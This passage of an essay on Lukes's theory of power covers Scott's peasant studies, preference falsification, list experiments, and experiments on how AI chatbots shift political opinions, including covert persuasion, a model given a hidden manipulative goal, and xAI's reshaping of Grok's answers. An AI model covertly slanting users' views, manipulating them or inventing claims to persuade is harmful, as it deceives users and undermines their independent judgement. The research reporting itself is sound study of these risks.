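The best-supported finding is that messages work better when they fit what people already believe. The study of German radio found this, and so did Voigtländer and Voth, who measured older prejudice by the votes antisemitic parties had won between 1890 and 1912. They estimated that Germans born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites even where those parties had won no votes. This effect grew by about another 4 points for every ten percentage points of the vote the parties had won. Nazi schooling therefore seems to have had some effect even in unsympathetic places, where Nazi radio backfired. This may be because children could not leave the classroom and faced the same message for years.

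When a state's message strengthens a prejudice that families had held for generations, the state may have made that prejudice much more dangerous, but it did not create it. Such cases therefore don't show that states can create wants.

Data from many countries could help to separate these conditions. V-Dem's *Varieties of Indoctrination* covers political control over the curriculum, teachers and the media in 160 countries, both democracies and dictatorships, from 1945 to 2021. It draws on information from 760 country experts (Neundorf 2023). The dataset measures how hard states try to indoctrinate people, or how well placed they are to do it, so researchers would have to combine it with opinion surveys to find out whether states succeed. *Enhancing Transparency and Replicability in Data Collection* (2025), which compares three international datasets on education, warns that seemingly trivial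 choices of method can change the conclusions. Countries that indoctrinate heavily also differ from others in many ways, so comparing countries will be less convincing than comparing provinces where the same textbook changed a year apart.

### Beliefs, policy views and deeper wants

Beliefs about the government have been the easiest to change. The textbook made Beijing's students think better of officials, and foreign news made other Beijing students think worse of them. Opinions that move in both directions like this are probably not deep commitments, though they may still affect behaviour. In a separate Asian survey, Chinese respondents who trusted local officials more were less likely to have joined a demonstration. Cantoni and colleagues calculate that, if trust has the same relationship to behaviour among the students, the textbook could make them 15–20% less likely to protest or refuse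 to pay taxes. But that relationship is only a correlation, and people may trust officials for the same reasons they avoid protests.

Views on policy have also changed. The new textbook made students more sceptical of free markets, and they were less likely to own stocks and bonds. East Germans' support for redistribution has lasted much longer, but they lived with the policy for decades as well as hearing it praised.

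States have had less success in changing what people value. The Chinese government also wanted students to identify with a multi-ethnic nation and to care more about the environment. Cantoni and colleagues found no statistically significant change in national identity or in cooperation with ethnic minorities, and students' views on the environment moved slightly away from the government's aim. The new textbook put little emphasis on environmental issues, so the environmental result is not a strong test.

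Nazi Germany is the best candidate for a state that changed people's deeper wants. The surveys asked how people would feel about having a Jewish neighbour or a Jew marrying into the family, and the answers reflect whom people want to live among as well as what they believe. Decades after the Nazi government fell, the generation that grew up under it was still more hostile to Jews than other generations on the combined measure that includes these questions. But most of that generation did not become committed antisemites, despite schooling of an intensity that few states have matched.

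None of these studies measured whether the changes in people's beliefs were against those people's interests. In the German case, the worst harm fell on Jews, whose wants the schools were not trying to shape. To show that the schools dominated their pupils in Lukes's sense, a researcher would also have to show how the schooling harmed the pupils, for example by making them more willing to volunteer for a war in which many of them died.

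## Belief or pretence among subordinate groups

Huang found in China that crude propaganda can deter protest without convincing anyone, so people may obey a government while believing little of what it tells them. James Scott thought that subordinate people throughout history have mostly obeyed in this way. If he was right, the third dimension of power is rare, because it requires changing what people want.

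### What the poor of Sedaka said in private

Scott (1985), in *Weapons of the Weak*, describes a Malaysian rice village of about seventy households, which he calls Sedaka. He spent fourteen months there between 1978 and 1980. Farmers in the village began growing two crops a year in 1972. Combine harvesters arrived in 1976 and eliminated about two-thirds of the wage work open to smallholders and landless labourers. As the richer farmers came to need their poorer neighbours less, they also showed them less respect.

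The poor rarely objected openly. A labourer called Hamzah worked for two rich political enemies, Haji Kadir and Bashir, and stayed on good terms with both. When Haji Kadir underpaid him for filling sacks with rice, Hamzah kept quiet because he might need work again. "I am angry in my heart," he told Scott. He could also list what his good manners had earned him, including credit at Bashir's shop and twenty measures of rice during an illness, when his brother got only five or six. Another labourer, Mansur, said he had joined the ruling party, UMNO, so that its rich members would give him work.

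Scott uses "public transcript" for what subordinate people say and do in front of the powerful, and "hidden transcript" for what they say when the powerful can't hear them. Pak Yah's brief appearance at the wedding of the daughter of Bashir, a local party leader, was part of the public transcript. Among friends, Pak Yah said that Bashir and the other local party leaders "want to bury us". The rich have a hidden transcript too. In public they played down their property, but a few boasted about it to Scott in private.

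The National Humanities Center reproduces testimony that includes both the public and the hidden transcript from a single day. Just before the American Civil War, a white preacher asked a group of enslaved people to raise their hands if they would pray for the South to win. They all raised their hands out of fear. That night they met in a hollow, where they could admit that they wanted the South to lose.

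Some resistance is public but disguised. Women in Sedaka tried to boycott farmers who used combines by refusing to transplant rice for them, but presented the boycott as a delay so that they could abandon it without admitting to anything. In an essay on everyday resistance, Scott argues that foot-dragging and false compliance are political acts even though nobody announces them. An observer who noticed only speeches and strikes would have found almost no politics among Sedaka's poor.

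### The case against false consciousness

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott extended the argument to slaves, serfs, untouchables and prisoners. He distinguished two claims about why such people comply. The thick claim is that they believe in the values that justify their position, as a serf might if he thinks God wants him to obey. The thin claim is that they merely think their position is natural and inevitable, as a serf might if he hates his lord but cannot imagine a world without lords.

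Scott's evidence against the thick claim is that subordinate people say very different things among themselves. In Sedaka, the poor rejected almost all of the account the rich gave of their own conduct. Historians of American slavery have found that people in the slave quarters practised a religion that emphasised liberation, and that they had their own justifications for stealing from their masters.

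But the private complaints in Sedaka were fairly conservative. The poor called the rich stingy by standards that both sides accepted, such as the duty to give alms after the harvest. Scott recognises that the poor may therefore have been appealing to an older ruling ideology, and replies that its rules served their material interests. They did, but a labourer who asks for a more generous landlord, and never for land of his own, may have had his wants shaped long before combine harvesters arrived.

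Smallholders never brought up land reform with Scott, but when he raised it, almost all of them were enthusiastic, and they often said that ten relong (about seven acres) would give a well-off family a comfortable living. This suggests that they wanted land but had kept quiet because reform seemed unattainable. But people can also warm to an idea on the spot when a sympathetic visitor suggests it.

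Scott disputes the thin claim by arguing that people do not approve of something just because they cannot avoid it. Farmers cannot avoid bad weather, yet they curse it and perform rituals to change it. He also argues that subordinate people can easily imagine a different order. They act out a world with the usual ranks reversed at Carnival in Catholic countries and Holi in India. Slave and peasant revolts have been fairly common and have almost always failed, so if the rebels misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful.

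The argument about the weather shows that people who think their position is inevitable may still consider it unjust. But this is what the thin claim says, and a belief in inevitability can keep people obedient whether or not they approve. A reader commenting on *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Little's review of Scott's 1990 book, attributes a similar objection to the political theorist Timothy Mitchell.

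Scott had already conceded in 1985 that a system of domination can define what people regard as realistic. He saw this as a mostly rational judgement of the odds, which people revise when the odds change. French peasants who sacked châteaux in 1789, for example, had not been discussing which ones to sack the year before. Lukes's theory requires asking whether the judgement is correct. Sedaka's poor had tried to stop the combine harvesters and failed, so their resignation was reasonable and is not evidence that their beliefs had been shaped. If they could have succeeded, but the rich had persuaded them otherwise, their resignation would be a clear case of the power to mislead.

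Scott allows two exceptions. People may come to accept a hierarchy if they have a prospect of rising in it or escaping low rank. They may also accept one if they have no place to talk freely, as in thought-reform camps and some prisons and psychiatric wards. He points out that even in Nazi concentration camps, only some inmates came to accept the guards' moral authority.

The first exception is larger than he suggests, because many modern employers and schools promise advancement. The second follows from the view, which Lahusen finds throughout *Weapons of the Weak*, that domination is rarely complete enough to stop people from forming a resistant culture of their own. Such a culture needs places where the powerful are not listening. By that standard, a workplace group chat belongs to the public transcript if its members expect their employer to read it, and so does anything they type to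 a chatbot they think reports to the employer.

### Lukes's replies

Lukes objects that Scott chose cases that favour his thesis. Scott writes that coercion "virtually inoculates the complier against willing compliance", because people threatened with force need no other reason to obey. If so, slaves and serfs are the people least likely to believe in their own subordination, and they are poor evidence about office workers. The objection is weaker against the study of Sedaka, where the poor could vote for the opposition and move to the city. Many did move, but those who stayed still hid their anger.

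Lukes's second objection is that Scott's method assumes its conclusion. Scott admits that nobody can tell from public behaviour alone how sincere it is, but where he has no record of private talk, he interprets compliance as a tactic. He can therefore treat any sign of agreement as pretence, which is the opposite bias to the one Polsby saw in theories of false consciousness. Scott opens his 1990 book with an Ethiopian proverb in which a wise peasant bows deeply to a passing lord and silently farts. Lukes responds by asking about "all the unwise peasants", whose deference may be sincere.

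The third objection is the strongest. Scott discusses the idea that people who pretend for long enough come to believe in the part they play, but he treats it as a rival to his own account and dismisses it. Lukes, following a critic named Farber, replies that the same person may both pretend and believe. A maid, for example, may mock her employer every evening and still be ashamed of her own accent. The American thinker W. E. B. Du Bois described such a state as "double consciousness", in which black Americans always saw themselves through the eyes of people who despised them.

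Private talk is not always sincere either. Scott notes that the men who gathered on Pak Yah's steps depended on one another for favours, which influenced what they said. A labourer who secretly admired Bashir would have been unwise to say so there. The hidden transcript can therefore make people seem more rebellious than they are, just as the public one can make them seem more loyal.

Lukes also thinks that "consent" and "resignation" are too crude to describe the ways people come to terms with weakness. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche speculated that slaves in the Roman Empire created a new morality by redescribing their weakness as humility and patience. Lukes grants that this is not history based on field research. But people do sincerely hold such values, and humility can comfort a servant and also make life easier for the master.

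Lukes concludes that Scott has not shown that the third dimension of power is absent, even in the societies Scott studied. Lukes is right, but that isn't evidence that it is present. Scott conceded something similar when he accepted that hidden resistance and shaped beliefs could both exist in Gaventa's valley.

### Several reasons at once

Most of the reasons on Tilly's checklist applied in Sedaka at the same time.

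| Tilly's reason | Evidence from Sedaka |
|---|---|
| They are rebelling in secret | Someone stole rice from rich men's fields at night, and women disguised a boycott as a delay |
| They get something in return | Hamzah got rice, credit and scarce jobs |
| They pursue esteem or identity | Poor families gave feasts they could hardly afford |
| They are unaware of their interests | Very little, though nobody mentioned land reform until Scott did |
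| Force and inertia hold them in place | Some villagers thought it safest to side with the governing party |
| They cannot afford to resist | A labourer who complained about his pay might not get the next job |

Hamzah gained from deference and would have suffered for defiance, and either reason might have been enough to keep him quiet. If his parents had also taught him to revere landlords, his public behaviour would have looked the same. Scott had to live next door and win Hamzah's trust to learn that Hamzah did not revere them, and a researcher cannot do that with a whole country.

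### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran gave the most influential account of pretence on a national scale. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he defined preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. The poor in Sedaka knew what their friends thought, but Kuran was more interested in people who hide their views even from one another, so that nobody knows how many others agree.

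He showed how much this can matter with a society of ten people. Each person will openly oppose the government once a certain percentage of the population already does so:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests whatever anyone else does, which brings the opposition to 10%. Everyone else is waiting for at least 20%, so the protest stops there. Now suppose the second person has a bad day with an official and becomes willing to join at 10%. Her joining makes 20%, which brings in the third person, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street. Only one person has changed, and only slightly. Kuran used this model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part. The calm before them was therefore not evidence of consent.

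Kuran thought that pretence also affects beliefs. If people never criticise an arrangement in public, the next generation hears only praise and may stop thinking of alternatives. He applied this argument to the Indian caste system, among other cases. In the invented port, a packer might praise night work because the foreman is listening, and her daughter, who has heard nothing else, might praise it sincerely. Scott's account would then fit the mother, while Lukes's would fit the daughter. A researcher could look for this pattern by checking whether public and private opinion differ less among people who grew up after open criticism ended.

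### Asking without asking

A list experiment is a survey technique for estimating how many people hold an opinion without any of them having to admit to it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and show each group a list of statements. The lists are the same except that one contains an additional, sensitive statement. Respondents report how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

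Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 people in towns like the port. Half of them see three harmless statements, such as "I can swim", and on average 1.40 of the statements are true of them. The other half see the same three statements plus "I approve of the cannery's owners", and their average is 1.95.

Estimated approval = 1.95 − 1.40 = 0.55, or 55%

If 80% say they approve in answer to a direct question, about 25% of the town seems to be pretending.

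This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about one, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 12 percentage points, so true approval could be anywhere from 43% to 67%. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 2.5 points. A list experiment of this size can detect widespread pretence, but it would easily miss a gap of five points.

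Privacy can also fail when someone dislikes the owners and none of the harmless statements is true of her, because the truthful answer, "zero", reveals her dislike. If she says "one" to hide it, estimated approval is too high. Researchers try to prevent this by including a statement that is true of almost everyone.

People also tend to undercount when a list is longer, even if they have nothing to hide, which biases the estimate downward. If the second group missed an average of 0.1 more statements than the first, true approval in the port would be 65%, and the researcher would have mistaken careless counting for fear. To check for this, researchers can add a harmless statement whose true frequency they already know and see whether the list method underestimates it.

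### Support for the governments of Russia and China

In early 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues used list experiments to test whether Vladimir Putin's approval ratings were real. They estimated his support at about 80%, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions. Checks with harmless statements suggested that part of the gap might exist because the list experiments undercounted support. They concluded that most Russians who said they approved of him meant it.

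The same researchers ran more list experiments between 2020 and 2022, and this time support was well below the level in direct polls. Russians may have become more afraid, since the government had jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and made it a crime to "discredit" the army. But the researchers presented the results as a warning about the method, because undercounting could also have lowered the estimates. In an online survey that Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub ran in April 2022, 68% of respondents said they supported the invasion of Ukraine when asked directly, compared with 53% by the list method. If both figures are roughly right, about one in seven respondents was pretending, and about half sincerely supported the war.

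Researchers have found larger gaps in China. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) tested four common measures of support for the government in an online survey, and found that direct questions overstated support by about 25 percentage points on each. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of respondents approved of the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did so in list experiments. They treat the lower figures as an upper limit, because frightened people may not trust a list either. That would be right if fear were the only source of error, but undercounting would make the list figures too low, so they are better read as rough estimates.

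Daniela Stockmann, Ashley Esarey and Jie Zhang (2018) presented evidence against the view that political fear explains why Chinese respondents overstate their trust in the government. People everywhere adjust their answers to seem respectable, and a Chinese respondent may praise the government for much the same reason that an American exaggerates how often he goes to church. Someone who does this is still pretending, but nobody has threatened him, and schools and television may have taught him what is respectable.

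Pretence on this scale should mostly cancel out in the study of Chinese textbooks, because it compared students who had used the old book with students who had used the new one, and both groups had similar reasons to flatter the government. The flattery would not cancel out if the new book had also taught students which answers officials like to hear.

The Russian and Chinese results suggest that belief and pretence are both common under authoritarian governments, and that sincere supporters usually outnumber pretenders. This counts against a strong version of Scott's thesis, although he was writing mainly about landlords and slave owners. The results give Lukes only limited support, because a list experiment cannot show why people sincerely approve. The Russians who admired Putin in 2015 had spent years watching television that his government controlled, but most had also grown richer during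 his time in office. To separate the two influences, a researcher would have to compare people with similar incomes who had watched different channels. Economists made a similar comparison to measure how independent Russian television affected votes, using the fact that only some parts of the country could receive it.

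## What AI does to political opinions in conversation

Unlike a television programme, which is the same for every viewer, a chatbot can ask people what they think and answer their objections. Researchers have run very large experiments to measure how much these conversations change political opinions. They randomly assign people either to a conversation or to a control group, which shows what participants would otherwise have thought. Crenson had no such group and had to infer the counterfactual from a neighbouring city.

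### What makes a model persuasive

The largest set of experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

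The average effect was 9.4 points, and the effect for the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 11.8. These figures measure shifts in average agreement rather than the share of people persuaded, so they are not comparable with the persuasion rates for textbooks and radio. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect, which would reduce a nine-point shift to three or four points.

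Conversation seems to make AI more persuasive. A 200-word message by a larger model, GPT-4.5, moved readers by 6.9 points, and conversations with the model moved people 3.6 points more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their studies were smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

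Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much various changes added to a model's effect:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o in place of older | 3.5 |
| A reward model to choose replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model to choose replies, in leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
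| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The reward model was a second model, trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore not limited to the few companies that can afford the largest models.

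Personalisation added surprisingly little to the models' persuasiveness, given how much people have worried about campaigns that target each voter's psychology. The models received each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and party, but no method of personalisation added more than a point.

### More facts and more errors

The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with checkable claims. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Across the instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

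Facts are often good reasons for people to change their minds, especially on subjects they have thought little about. But nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, so participants must have taken many of them on trust. Some may also have treated the large number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

A model with web search rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when it was told to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. It therefore made about twice as many accurate claims when told to use facts, and at least four times as many inaccurate ones.

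The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The errors probably occur because a model that has to produce 25 supporting facts runs out of solid ones.

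The most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate. A campaign that trained a model only to persuade could therefore spread a lot of false information, even if no one asked the model to do so.

### Candidates, advertisements and champion debaters

A companion study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, found that brief chats with AI moved voters in the United States, Canada and Poland towards the candidate they liked less, even shortly before the 2024 US election between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. It also found that much of the persuasion came from facts and evidence. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain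 truthful". In an election, such errors are worse than random ones because they favour one side.

Unlike those two studies, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots directly with ordinary campaigning, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, a short campaign video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four models raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video the researchers had tested earlier on other people. The chatbots were more persuasive per person, but they may not have been more persuasive per minute of attention, since the videos lasted no more than a minute and the median conversation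 had seven turns.

The second experiment used newer models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8.

Unlike the earlier studies, Chen and colleagues found that instructing models to use information made no difference to persuasion on average. The instruction, which they took from Hackenburg and colleagues, helped Claude and Grok slightly but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Without it, GPT-5 often urged people to do something specific, such as calling their state representative, and conversations with more of this advice showed larger shifts. That is only a correlation, and a model may urge action mainly on people who already seem convinced. Still, the instruction's mixed results are a good reason not to assume that relying heavily on facts is the best technique for every model.

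*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems were still more persuasive, by 4.6 points. Of the people who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

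Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. This supports the view that AI persuades through volume, although shorter replies leave less room for every technique, not only for facts. The coaching led debaters to make about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, with no clear gain in persuasion. But at 0.3 points per claim, the expected gain was only about half a point, too small for this experiment to detect.

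### Getting people to act

Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

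The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign the petition. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters therefore seem to be separate skills, and a model's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

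### Ordinary use and the 2026 midterms

In nearly all these experiments, people had agreed to talk about politics for money. The British participants in the *Science* study could leave after two turns without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, so the fee alone doesn't explain why they kept talking. Still, they had joined a study, and people using a chatbot to plan a holiday have no such reason to discuss politics.

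In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly for whatever they liked. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' opinions of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into a conversation. The rest kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

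Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, the vote would have differed by about 1 percentage point in the first case and 21 in the second.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers added features after five weeks to encourage talk about the economy. But the mentions also had little effect when they occurred. Among people who received at least one argument because of the covert instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings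 heard more than twice as many arguments, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

Participants also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. These results are strong evidence about a single issue over two months, but weaker evidence about a slant that runs through answers on many subjects for years, or one that developers put in through post-training.

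Political campaigns can start conversations about politics with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of candidates were using AI to hold text conversations with voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. One was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". The systems work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some only record what voters care about, while others try to change their minds. But voters can ignore a text, so the number of conversations is a poor measure of how many minds were changed.

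Voters also went to chatbots themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that millions of Americans were using AI for election information, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about one in ten thousand asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. People who raise the subject are paying attention, as participants in experiments do, but they also tend to be the most politically engaged, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

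### Stated opinions and lasting wants

Most of these experiments measured what people said a few minutes after a conversation. Some participants may have changed their ratings out of politeness, which would be a mild form of preference falsification. The voters in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they could guess what the researchers were looking for. The effects that lasted a month and the signatures on real petitions are harder to explain this way.

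The third dimension of power requires changing what people want in a way that keeps a conflict from arising. A shift of three or four points after a month could prevent a conflict over a tax, for example, if people would otherwise have protested against it. But the researchers did not test whether anyone gave up a grievance. In the petition experiments, AI instead brought people into open political conflict by getting them to make demands of their government.

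The models also argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, so the experiments do not show anyone using AI against other people's interests. They are better evidence of a capacity to change opinions, and by 2005 Lukes defined power as a capacity. That capacity depends on reach as well as persuasiveness. The evidence so far suggests that a company can shift many people's opinions if it gets them to sit through an argument, but very few if it only slips an occasional remark into conversations.

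A closer test of Lukes's idea would follow people for longer and look at what they do. If the cannery gave its packers an assistant that defended night work, a researcher could compare them over several years with packers at a similar plant without one. If the packers with the assistant complained less but fell ill at the same rate, that would be some evidence of the third dimension. The researcher would still have to rule out that they kept quiet because they thought the cannery could read their messages.

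### When the reasons are true, false or selected

Lukes said that rational persuasion both is and is not power. Which half matters more depends partly on the reasons the persuader gives. Suppose the cannery pays for a chatbot to answer packers' questions before the union vote, and Marta asks it whether she should vote yes.

If it accurately tells her the illness figures, the likely pay rise, the dues and the risk of closure, she can weigh them as she would if a well-informed friend had told her. The cannery has still affected her vote, which may be an exercise of power by Lukes's later definition. But that influence is hard to call domination when nothing has misled her and she can reject the reasons she was given.

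If the chatbot repeats the newspaper's false story about a strike closing a cannery up the coast, she may reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion. She has accepted the reason herself, but only because she thinks it is true. Lukes's power to mislead covers this case. The finding that lies have no special advantage in persuasion does not show that true arguments are reliably more persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an open question whether AI can produce true and false beliefs equally well.

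The hardest case is a chatbot that tells Marta only true things but leaves out the illness figures. A fact-checker who assessed each claim separately would rate them all accurate, so the 81% accuracy in the *Science* study does not mean that 81% of the persuasion was fair. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading messages, offers a better standard. It defines a message as misleading to the extent that it encourages a different interpretation from the one the evidence and context support, whether or not its statements are true.

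That standard is difficult to apply. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments with AI and human persuaders in which 51% of the AI conversations contained false statements and 37% contained statements that were misleading but technically true. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure manipulation more broadly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations with people in the United States, Britain and India, and told it to use manipulative techniques in one condition and not to deceive in another. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful, so counting them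 is a poor way to estimate a model's influence. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from selecting the evidence.

A researcher could measure that by telling people afterwards what the chatbot had left out. If Marta turned against the union after hearing about dues and closures, then changed back when she saw the illness figures, the chatbot's selection of facts had determined her answer. If she kept to her decision, there would be a much stronger case that she had accepted the reasons for herself.

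People seem to be less easily persuaded when they can see how someone is trying to influence them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an AI agent moved people by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief it was promoting, but by only 3.3 points when they saw its manipulative tactics pointed out on screen during the chat. Labels that only identify content as AI-generated have not reduced manipulation, according to Bengio and colleagues. This suggests that people need to know which tactics a chatbot is using, as well as that it is an AI. But a warning may also make people distrust sound arguments, so it protects them only if it reduces their trust in bad arguments more than in good ones.

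Lawyers and canvassers select their facts too, and few people would call that domination, because the other side usually gets to reply. Argyle similarly writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that letting the better argument win requires reliable information about many positions. In the main experiments on AI persuasion, each conversation had one persuader and no opponent, so the effects may be smaller where rivals argue back. If Marta heard the illness figures from the union, the cannery's selection would matter less. But if the cannery has an AI system and the union has only volunteers, the packers will hear from both sides and still get far more of their reasons from the cannery.

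## How ownership, advertising and politics filter what language models say

In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that news can be one-sided even if nobody arranges it. Their account, which they called the propaganda model, was about American newspapers and television, but each part of it has a counterpart in the way companies make and run language models. The cannery's chatbot could therefore leave out the illness figures without anyone at the cannery arranging it.

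### Five filters

Herman and Chomsky thought that news passes through five filters before it reaches the public. Wealthy owners with other business interests control the large media companies. Advertisers provide much of these companies' income. Reporters rely on governments and corporations for a regular supply of free material. Powerful people can punish unwelcome coverage with complaints, lawsuits and threats, which Herman and Chomsky called flak. The last filter is a dominant ideology that makes some opinions unacceptable, which they identified in 1988 as anti-communism.

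The filters work without a conspiracy because they affect who gets hired, what is cheap to report and which stories an editor expects to regret publishing. A reporter can sincerely believe everything she writes and still owe her job to those beliefs.

| Filter | In the port's newspaper | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The cannery's owners print it | Goals of post-training, and the system prompt |
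| Advertising | Shops that live off cannery wages buy the adverts | Sponsored answers, and caution about subjects that upset advertisers |
| Sourcing | Reporters copy the cannery's press releases | Training text, licensed articles and search results |
| Flak | The owners' lawyers complain about a story on illness | Lawsuits, public campaigns and threats to government contracts |
| Dominant ideology | Everyone assumes that the cannery's success is the town's success | Assumptions in the training text and among people who rate replies |

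Herman and Chomsky tested their propaganda model by comparing coverage of similar events. American papers gave far more space to Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest whom the secret police of Communist Poland murdered in 1984, than to priests and nuns murdered in Latin American countries allied with the United States. Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago provides the same kind of evidence, which is also the best kind to look for in language models.

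### What Musk changed in Grok

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner shaping a chatbot. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which answers questions publicly on his social network, X. Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke".

The company pursued this partly through post-training. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, published in February 2025, describes a document in which xAI told the workers who rated Grok's replies to watch for "woke ideology". xAI gave "a hard yes" as the right answer to whether white people can experience racism, and marked a reply about racism's effects on marginalised groups as a violation of its principles. It also told workers to be unbiased. Four of them felt that the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one thought that xAI's process for training raters seemed designed to screen out people on the left. If so,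 it is very close to what Herman and Chomsky described, since raters who already agree with the owner need few instructions.

A company can change a model's answers faster through its system prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over a holiday weekend in July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The New York Times measured the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation under system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that under the May prompt, Grok declined to judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, a user complained about an answer that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier,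 and Musk promised to fix it. Under the July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

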